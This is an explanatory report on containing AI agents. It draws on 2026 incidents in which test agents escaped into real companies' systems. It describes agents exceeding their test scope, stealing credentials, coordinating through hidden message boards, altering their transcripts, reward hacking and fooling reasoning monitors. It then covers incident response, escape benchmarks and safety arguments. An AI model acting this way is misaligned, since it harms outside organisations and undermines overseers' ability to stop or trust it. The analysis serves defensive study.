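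For the same reason, the cases can't establish the sceptics' general claim. They do show that current agents can find unknown flaws in real systems and combine them quickly, even when nobody has asked them to leave the test. An operator can no longer assume that an undiscovered flaw is safe. Agents breached Hugging Face's production systems, which were professionally defended, though they were not a sandbox.

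OpenAI, one of the best-resourced AI companies in the world, left a shared service in place for two months after agents began to misuse it. It closed this way out in July by removing Artifactory from the research environment, but its researchers also lost a way to give agents software. Anthropic didn't know that its own tests were online. If containment requires applying the principles throughout, most organisations that run agents will find it at least as hard as these two companies did.

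## Detecting, stopping and recovering

Once a boundary has failed, the damage depends largely on how soon people notice and what they can do about it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current guidance on responding to security incidents. It replaced an edition from 2012, when most incidents were narrow and a response usually took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the guidance treats preparing for incidents as part of everyday risk management.

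When an agent exceeds its limits, its operator has to notice, decide whether the problem is serious, stop the run, isolate the machines involved, revoke credentials, preserve evidence, tell those affected, repair the weakness and approve a restart. The order is not strict. For example, responders need to save evidence before they wipe a machine, and they need to tell a company that its passwords have leaked before the repair is finished.

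### How long each organisation took

The table compares the delays in the three cases from the summer of 2026. The first row gives the earliest sign that each organisation later found in its own records. For OpenAI, that sign is the first known case of agents writing a file of their own to the package service, about three weeks before the first message.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
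| Earliest sign | 20 April | January | 25 July |
| Staff first noticed something | Late May | 23 July | 28 July |
| Staff understood that agents had attacked outsiders | 20 July | 24 July | 28 July |
| Containment | Began stopping runs on 19 July; shut down the last version of the model on 29 July | Stopped all hacking evaluations on 23 July | Stopped all runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July |
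| Earliest sign to first stop | About thirteen weeks | About six months | About three days |

Most of OpenAI's delay came after staff had noticed something. Anthropic and AISI stopped their tests on the day they noticed a problem, so their delay was in noticing it. OpenAI's shutdown came six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out, too late to limit that intrusion.

AISI responded quickly, within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been acting against real people since 25 July. AISI explains that it was not monitoring the evaluation itself, so its general security monitoring picked up the unusual traffic only after the fact. AISI might have taken longer to find out if the agent had not used Tor.

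The most serious attempt lasted 34.5 hours, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026). During that time, a member of the public warned on GitHub that the agent's code was malware. The agent was using invented identities, so the warning had no obvious way of reaching AISI.

### Noticing

To notice an agent's misbehaviour in time, an operator needs monitors that follow the agent while it runs and people to receive the alerts. Anthropic had transcripts of its incidents for months, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company monitored only some high-risk evaluations in real time. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

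AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action during an evaluation. OpenAI has extended the monitors that read its models' written reasoning, and is adding tripwires and automated probes that test whether the alarms still work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate in hindsight, already knowing what the monitors should have caught.

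Outsiders may notice an attack before the organisation whose systems are carrying it out, and Nelson and colleagues recommend giving them a way to report it to that organisation. OpenAI learned of the breach at Hugging Face from a blog post on 16 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day, only as a customer worried about its own data. Neither company yet knew that the attacker was a group of OpenAI's agents.

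### Why OpenAI's early warnings did not lead to a halt

Someone then has to decide whether an alert is an incident. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to write down in advance what counts as an incident and which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down systems. Without criteria, staff have to argue about each case as it comes up, and if it isn't clear who has authority, they may agree that a run is dangerous and still wait for someone senior to stop it.

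Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and did not act on others. One team saw a message board in late May, but the people who led the response in early July had not learned of its significance. On 27 June the on-call staff traced an alert about network scanning to ExploitGym, but let the run continue.

OpenAI hasn't explained that decision, but the setting suggests a possible reason. ExploitGym tests hacking skill, so activity that looks like hacking is normal during a run. The responders learned where the activity came from when they traced the alert to ExploitGym, but they still did not know whether it was within the limits of the test.

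OpenAI opened an incident on 5 July, after its package service had crashed. The responders treated it mainly as a compromised service, which they repaired. OpenAI now acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. It is writing a list of behaviours that must trigger escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs, both of which had happened by the end of May.

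#### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If the responders cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

This reverses the burden of proof. In June the run continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule a run must pause if nobody can clear it. But the rule depends on what responders count as a false alert. The June alert was accurate, but the staff judged that it did not justify stopping the run. If responders may dismiss an accurate alert because it came from a hacking test, they could make the same mistake within the half-hour.

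Anthropic has had a similar problem with its training environments. Its automated monitors flagged some as flawed, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### Stopping the run and isolating the machines

People with the authority to stop a run also need a way to tell which run to stop. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine hosting their containers and created an administrator account.

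If responders had paused the runs within 30 minutes of the alert, the agents would have been stopped about two hours before they read the secrets. But the alert was about unusual activity by the package service's accounts, and OpenAI connected it to ExploitGym only later. To act within half an hour, responders need a record that links accounts and machines to particular runs, and a tested way to stop those runs. OpenAI is building a tool that can find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task.

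Stopping the agents does not remove what they have set up. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI also initially blocked all outgoing traffic from its research sandboxes. Some of the agents' work was on other companies' machines, which OpenAI could not shut down.

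An operator also needs a complete list of where a model is running. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of models involved. Six days later, OpenAI found another version from the same family still running with little traffic.

Defenders sometimes let an intruder continue in a controlled environment to learn more. Nelson and colleagues warn that waiting can be dangerous because the intruder may gain more access in the meantime. The danger is greater with agents that can go from one server to controlling several clusters in half a day, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

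### Revoking credentials

Before an incident, the operator needs to know which credentials an agent holds, which others it could read and how to cancel them all. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents obtained year-long access tokens for the package service. Ending the run does not cancel these tokens, and any other agent that finds one can use it.

Cancelling tokens one at a time also fails if the intruder can make more. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package service used to sign its tokens, which let them issue themselves administrator access. On 19 July, agents running a different model found copies of key material that the earlier agents had left in the service's storage. They used it to gain administrator access too. OpenAI needed to replace the signing key and delete whatever the first agents had left behind.

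The 956 secrets included credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. After a theft like that, responders have to check that the intruder hasn't tampered with the monitoring before they use it to confirm that the intruder has gone.

### Preserving evidence

Rebuilding a compromised machine destroys much of the evidence on it, so responders need somewhere to copy the data first. OpenAI kept the package service's storage when it took the service offline on 5 July. Nelson and colleagues also recommend recording what responders do, protecting those records from alteration and limiting who can read them, since the records may describe unfixed flaws.

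An agent's transcript is not enough evidence on its own, because some of OpenAI's agents altered parts of theirs. Investigators also need logs that the agents can't reach. The volume of records is another problem. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of AI model credits during its investigation.

Investigators can search carefully and still miss an incident if nobody has kept a full list of runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first review, which missed the January incident, relied on AI agents to search for relevant transcripts. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an intrusion continue undetected elsewhere.

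Courts and regulators may want the evidence too. By late August, the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios.

### Telling those affected

Notifying other organisations lets them protect themselves and can help the investigation. When OpenAI alerted Hugging Face to the stolen credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack.

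An operator should decide beforehand who may contact outsiders, which laws apply and how to reach the right people quickly. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the affected organisations on Monday. It was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account three days later. Anthropic did not learn of the January attack until August, so it could not have notified the organisation attacked before then.

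AISI had to tell individuals as well as companies, because an agent had sent messages to real people. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left on the site and to notify the users they had contacted.

### Repair and restart

A repair has to deal with every way the intruder got in and everything it left behind. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking restored systems for signs of compromise before using them again, then monitoring them to confirm that the repair worked. OpenAI's restart on 7 July, for example, went ahead when responders understood only part of the incident. They had closed the route by which agents became administrators but did not know how important the message board was, and agents soon had a new one.

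Recovery may require repairing the model as well as the machines. OpenAI reports the agents that created the new board came from a model it had trained while the first board was in use. Rebuilding the service deleted the old messages but could not remove anything the model had learned from that period. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of this model and models derived from it.

Developers have something like a clean backup, because they save a model's weights at intervals during training. In February, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, went back to a version saved three days earlier, and changed the training environments before continuing. Restoring an earlier version works only if the developer can tell when the behaviour began, which is harder if nobody was looking for it.

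#### Who approves the restart

Researchers waiting for a test's results have a reason to want it running again, so someone else should approve the restart. OpenAI is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After July, it reviewed workloads case by case and set conditions on their network access, instructions and monitoring. In late August, some workloads were slowly resuming, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

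Anthropic paused the hacking evaluations that outside organisations ran on its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. Before restarting its own, it moved the riskiest ones to stronger sandboxes and searched recent transcripts for escapes. It found none, though models had exploited several configuration mistakes without compromising anything outside the sandbox. Higher-risk training environments stayed paused for several weeks, and some were still awaiting human review at the end of August.

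Outside testing resumed under new rules. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to run them in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The sandbox may connect only to the model's own service, and testers must check this before each evaluation. Exceptions are possible, but for unreleased models Anthropic will first work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

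Before testing begins, testers should have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that the task has a solution. During a run, a monitor given the permitted scope should end the exercise if the model goes beyond it.

Testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A configuration mistake can make the second sentence false, and Claude has used a false statement of this kind as a reason to treat real companies as simulations. The first sentence remains a clear instruction even if the model does have access.

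These rules address the known causes of Anthropic's incidents. But Anthropic has asked testers to commit to them, which is weaker than inspecting their systems, and neither Anthropic nor its tester knew it had made July's mistake.

### Stopping without waiting for a person

For its hacking evaluations, Anthropic has built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious. If a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if the staff it pages do not respond quickly. OpenAI's "end goal" is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

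The argument for automatic stopping is that it is faster than a person. OpenAI's half-hour is quick for someone who has just woken up, but an agent already inside another company's network can do a lot in that time.

The argument against pausing the whole evaluation after every alarm is that some alarms will be false. Suppose an evaluation has 20,000 runs and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. If each alarm ends only the run that caused it, the operator loses 20 good runs and can repeat them. If each alarm pauses the whole evaluation until someone investigates, there will be 20 unnecessary pauses, and staff may start dismissing alarms to get the work finished.

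This favours ending single runs automatically and leaving wider shutdowns to people. But in July the agents shared their discoveries, so the others could still have used what one run had found after it was ended. An operator could address this by automatically stopping more runs when several set off the same alarm.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the agent is doing. Staff can restart a test, but an agent stopped halfway through moving a company's database may leave neither copy complete. Someone could set off the alarm on purpose to disrupt the company. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment, such as halting an infected container, and letting staff choose other measures.

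Automatic stopping during training may also reward a model for avoiding the monitor instead of for behaving well, if the model scores badly whenever the monitor catches it. Anthropic modified the training version of its classifier to reduce this incentive.

### What a shutdown cannot undo

After a company replaces a stolen password, the thief still knows whatever they read while it worked. During the July attack, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset on Hugging Face. Deleting the dataset stops new downloads but doesn't remove copies other people have already made.

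The same is true of software that an agent has released. Fifteen outside systems ran Claude Mythos 5's package before PyPI removed it. Ending the model's run would not have removed the code from those systems or returned the credentials it had collected. The systems' owners had to find out that they were affected and then deal with the consequences themselves.

Copied model weights would be even harder to deal with than credentials, which their issuer can cancel. Weights work on any sufficiently powerful computer, and their owner has no way to cancel them. If an agent or a thief had a copy running elsewhere, the developer could not stop it by shutting down its own servers or correct its behaviour with further training. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the weights of the models involved into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption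 keys, but such measures protect only the copies that a developer still controls.

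## Measuring whether containment works

Before an agent can reach anyone else's servers, its operator needs to know how often the containment boundary fails, how much harm follows, and how long the agent can continue before someone stops it. Suppose one company's sandbox fails once in 100 runs, but it contains only invented data and an alarm ends the run within a minute. Another company's sandbox fails once in 10,000 runs, but its agent holds production passwords and nobody reads the logs until the end of the month. The second company's system is probably more dangerous, even though its sandbox fails 100 times less often.

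Failure rate, harm and delay each need a separate test. Testers measure the failure rate by attacking the boundary many times. They measure the harm by starting on the far side of the boundary and recording the worst thing they can complete. They can measure the delay by having a harmless program take a forbidden action at a random time and timing the response. The timing should start at the forbidden action, not at the alert. At AISI in July 2026, the alert came about three days after the action.

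### Putting the attacker in the agent's place

Most published tests of containment measure only the failure rate. One example is the evaluation in *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026). The Parallax design splits a personal AI agent into two separate programs. One contains the language model and has no access to files, the network or tools. It can only send proposed actions to the other program, the engine, which checks them and carries out those it approves.

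Fokou treats the language model's side as fully compromised and allows for attacks on the checker itself. The engine is the trusted computing base, and Fokou assumes that the attacker cannot alter the engine's code or run programs on the computer by another route.

The checker has up to four stages. Fixed rules settle the obvious cases. A pattern-matcher and a small trained classifier then look for signs of an attack, and either can block the action. A separate language model judges actions that remain doubtful, and a person decides any cases the model cannot settle. If a stage breaks down, the engine blocks the action.

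Fokou first tested the system with real models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused to propose any of the harmful actions, whether or not the checker was on, so those trials could not show whether the checker worked. Fokou therefore removed the model and sent harmful tool calls straight to the checker, a method Fokou calls Assume-Compromise Evaluation. A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, did comply with harmful requests in a brief manual test.

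| | Default settings | Maximum security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks blocked | 277 of 280 | 280 of 280 |
| Legitimate actions wrongly blocked | 0 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

The default settings skip the classifier for seven kinds of action, including writing files and sending email, because it often mistakes legitimate ones for attacks. The classifier was trained on prompt-injection text, not agents' actions. The language model judges those seven kinds of action instead, and it let three ambiguous attacks through, including a file deletion it considered low-risk. Fokou deliberately shows this model only the proposed action, which makes it harder to manipulate but leaves it without the context to settle such cases.

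The scores probably overstate how well Parallax would do against new attacks. Early tests exposed gaps in the rules, such as missing protection for files that hold passwords. Fokou closed the gaps, added 17 patterns to the pattern-matcher and reported results for the improved version without using a separate set of new attacks. Each test case also specifies a single tool call, even in the category for attacks that build up over many steps. A real attacker could see which calls the checker refused and adjust the next one.

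The language model made 73 of the 280 blocks that Fokou breaks down by stage. Fokou argues that the system stays safe with only its rules and classifier, but the published results include no run without the language model. The tests also begin at the checker, so they provide no evidence about the wall between the two programs. The checker also doesn't examine the contents of a script that the agent asks to run.

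Finally, the score counts every failure equally, whether the agent deletes a temporary file or sends private data to a stranger. Parallax saves a copy of a file before changing or deleting it, so the user could probably recover from the deletion but not from the leak. The testing method is more useful than the score, because any developer can send forbidden requests to a checker without first fooling a model.

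### Benchmarks of sandbox strength

SandboxEscapeBench measures whether an agent can escape a container and read a file on the host machine. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 tasks, each with a known type of weakness planted in it. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes is still confined.

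AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that no model had solved the hardest tasks, which would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, then solved every task at least once in five attempts. It could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the earlier models' budget, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the model itself. In all 14 of its failed runs, the sandbox stopped responding. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the attempt.

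These scores measure the model's skill. They can't show how strong anyone's sandbox is, because the researchers planted the weaknesses. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) draws the same distinction and studies the properties of sandboxes that limit how many flaws they have and how easily an attacker can reach those flaws. It notes that SandboxEscapeBench covers only containers and that gVisor and Firecracker had no equivalent test.

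*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveys six papers on escapes and attacks. One of them, RedCode, uses more than 4,000 cases to test how willing 19 language models are to run or write risky code. SandboxEval comes closer to testing a boundary directly, because it checks whether model-written code can leak data, change files without permission or reach the network from inside a particular test system. An operator assessing a particular sandbox would learn more from a test like SandboxEval than from a model's escape score.

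A benchmark's results also depend on how well it contains the agent being tested. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that is supposed to find flaws in software but instead leaves its container, reads the answers and gets full marks. The paper concludes that a test environment must be more secure than the software under test. This is hard even for specialists. While Marchand and colleagues were developing SandboxEscapeBench, models found four ways out that the designers had not intended.

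### The arithmetic of layers

Designers usually combine several safeguards so that an attacker has to defeat them all. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail for different reasons. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measurements of any AI system.

Suppose three safeguards each fail once in 100 times, and a failure of one makes failure of the others no more likely. The probability that all three fail together is:

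0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats all three at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes several ways to model it in a handbook for risk analysts. The simplest is the beta-factor model, which divides a component's probability of failure, *Q*, into an independent part and a shared part:

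*Q* = (1 − β)*Q* + β*Q*

Here β is the fraction of failures with a shared cause, so β = 0.1 and *Q* = 0.01. The shared part is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The independent parts add 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, which is less than one in a million. The three safeguards therefore fail together about once in 1,000 times, a thousand times more often than in the first calculation.

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly reduce the risk, because it would fail along with the others. Halving β would halve the risk, so a designer with three similar safeguards should usually look for what they have in common before adding another.

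The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every safeguard in the group, which leaves out causes that defeat only two of the three. Nuclear plants typically use finer models, but the NRC considers the beta factor useful when data are scarce, as they are for AI containment.

Safeguards that look different can still share a weak part. The NRC handbook mentions a 1998 event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, which had both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps for the same job. The packing, a kind of seal, failed in both types.

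Anthropic found a comparable weakness when it tested which of its monitors would have caught its 2026 incidents. New monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the case in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

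Nobody has published a measured β for safeguards around AI agents. An operator can still list the dependencies that each pair of safeguards shares, such as a text, a model, a service or one team's assumptions. At OpenAI in July 2026, both the sandbox and the outbound network controls made an exception for the same package service.

### What a clean record can prove

Testers who attack a boundary 300 times without success can't conclude that it never fails. If *p* is the probability of failure in one trial, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally look for the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

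(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Dividing 3 by the number of trials, when there were no failures, gives the approximate upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. This shortcut is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, provided there were more than 30 patients. After 300 clean trials, the upper limit is 1%. Parallax's record of no false alarms in 50 legitimate actions is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, if those 50 are typical of ordinary work.

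Showing that a risk is very small takes an enormous number of trials. To show that a boundary fails less than once in a million trials, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, and a software update could make the results out of date. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* observes that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it is as reliable as it needs to be.

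#### An adversary who chooses the moment

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the system will face. For example, a network filter might stop working for five minutes a day while it restarts. If testers try it 300 times at random moments, they have about a one in three chance of missing the gap every time. They will then report an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, which is correct for random moments, since the filter is down only 0.35% of the time. But an agent that works out when the filter restarts can get through on every attempt.

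In *Programming Satan's Computer*, the cryptographers Ross Anderson and Roger Needham compare designing against such an opponent to programming a computer that gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier, in the foreword to *Security Engineering*, contrasts this with ordinary reliable software, which only has to handle random errors. The rule of three works for random errors. It can also be used for the false-alarm rate, because legitimate users are not looking for requests that the checker will wrongly refuse.

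Repeated trials with AI agents may not be independent either. If 300 copies of a model all try the same unsuccessful approach, the testers learn little more than they would from one copy. A tester who finds that containment held in all 300 trials should therefore also report how many different approaches the attacker tried and whether it could choose when to attack.

### Six runs in 141,006 and ten in 122

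Two failure counts from the incidents of 2026 measure different things, so their rates are not directly comparable. Anthropic initially reported that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12.

| | Anthropic | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs included | Runs from many evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet | Runs of one challenge on two simulated networks |
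| Internet access | Open by mistake in the affected runs | Open on purpose |
| What counted | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems | Any action beyond the scope of the test, including failed attempts |

Anthropic's count shows how rarely a serious break-in was found in a large, varied set of tests. AISI's shows how often agents exceeded their instructions in one difficult test. Neither figure measures how often a sandbox fails, because the agents in both cases could already reach the internet.

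AISI's figure also combines models that behaved very differently. Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. The other five models stayed in scope in all 44 of their combined runs, but by the rule of three their true rate could still be nearly 7%.

The number of runs is a poor measure of harm. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm, while in four of Anthropic's six runs a model broke into the same company and reached its production data.

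#### Cases that a search misses

If a search misses cases, the reported rate will be too low. Anthropic's first search missed a seventh run, and its later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, roughly 3,000 times lower than the original rate. The rate is lower because the larger total includes many transcripts from training and other work in which such an attack was much less likely. The models and sandboxes were the same.

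The wider search found all four known incidents again. This is some evidence that it works, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would have a one in 16 chance of finding all four. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers of medical trials to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects before accepting a report that there were none.

If a search catches only half of all failures and finds none in *n* runs, the rule of three's upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. An operator can estimate what fraction a search catches by hiding known failures among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. The estimate will be too high if the hidden failures are more obvious than the real ones.

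### Proving that a mechanism works

A mathematical proof can cover every situation a system might meet, while testing covers only some of them. In formal verification, engineers write an exact specification of what a program should do and then prove that its code meets it, using software to check each step of the proof. The best-known example in operating systems is seL4, a kernel with roughly 10,000 lines of code. In 2009 its developers finished proving that the kernel's C code meets its specification, whatever the programs running on it request.

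If its assumptions hold, a proof like this covers an adversary who chooses when to attack, because it applies at every moment. One assumption is that the hardware matches its description, so a processor fault could still let an attacker through. The kernel is also close to what Anderson wanted in 1972, a security mechanism small enough to analyse completely, but the proof still took years of expert work.

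A mechanism that is proven to enforce its policy will also enforce a bad policy. Suppose a kernel is proven to let a program use the network only with an administrator's permission, and the administrator gives that permission to the wrong agent. The proof is still correct, but the agent can send data out. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, verifying that a policy captures what users and the system require is an open research problem.

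Tests and proofs therefore catch different mistakes. A proof can rule out whole classes of error in a small trusted component, which testing cannot do. But verifying a kernel would not have revealed the unintended network connection behind Anthropic's incidents, which a single test could have found.

### Written safety arguments

A safety case is a written argument that combines test results and proofs to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the agent that drafts replies to customers, the main claim might be that no customer record leaves the company without a person's approval. The argument would divide this into smaller claims and give evidence for each. One might be that the agent can send data only through its replies, and another that nobody can change a reply after it is approved.

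*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about deployment should be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. If a company has excellent results from escape tests but can't show that its logs are complete, its claim that no agent has escaped has only weak support. Averaging the two would let the good test results make up for possible gaps in the logs. The paper's threat model also includes attacks on the evidence itself, a realistic concern after some of OpenAI's agents tampered with their transcripts.

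They recommend keeping enough records for a reviewer to interpret each test, including the software versions, scenarios, attacks, system responses and any staff interventions. The versions matter because a result from one version of a sandbox may not apply to a later one. The company should also record which risks the test did not cover.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that people can rarely be certain of a claim about safety, so expert judgement will remain important. A small doubt about a claim can add more to the overall failure probability than the claimed failure rate does. Suppose a reviewer is 99% sure that a boundary fails less than once in a million attempts, but has no idea how often it fails if that belief is wrong. In the worst case it would then fail every time, so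 the reviewer can't rule out an overall failure probability of about one in 100.

### What an outside auditor would need to see

A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in the conclusion, which is one reason to have outsiders check it. Six US companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

The incidents of 2026 suggest what an auditor of containment should ask for.

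| What the auditor needs | The problem it addresses |
| --- | --- |
| A complete list of models, test runs and places where agents work | Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts, and OpenAI found another version of a model running after it thought it had shut them all down |
| Permission to test the boundary from inside | Anthropic and its supplier both believed that their test machines were offline |
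| Logs from systems that agents cannot change | Some of OpenAI's agents made commands appear to return false results |
| Dismissed alerts, failed tests and exceptions to the rules | OpenAI's staff traced an alert to a hacking test in June and let the run continue |
| Records of when each incident began and when staff stopped it | The time from alert to response leaves out the period when nobody had noticed |

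An auditor who saw only policies and summaries would probably have missed most of these problems.

Access to staff matters too, because logs rarely show why somebody made a decision. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators. OpenAI's earlier arrangement excluded any assessment of its safeguards, so an auditor working under similar terms could explain how agents behaved during an incident but could not judge whether the company's containment works.
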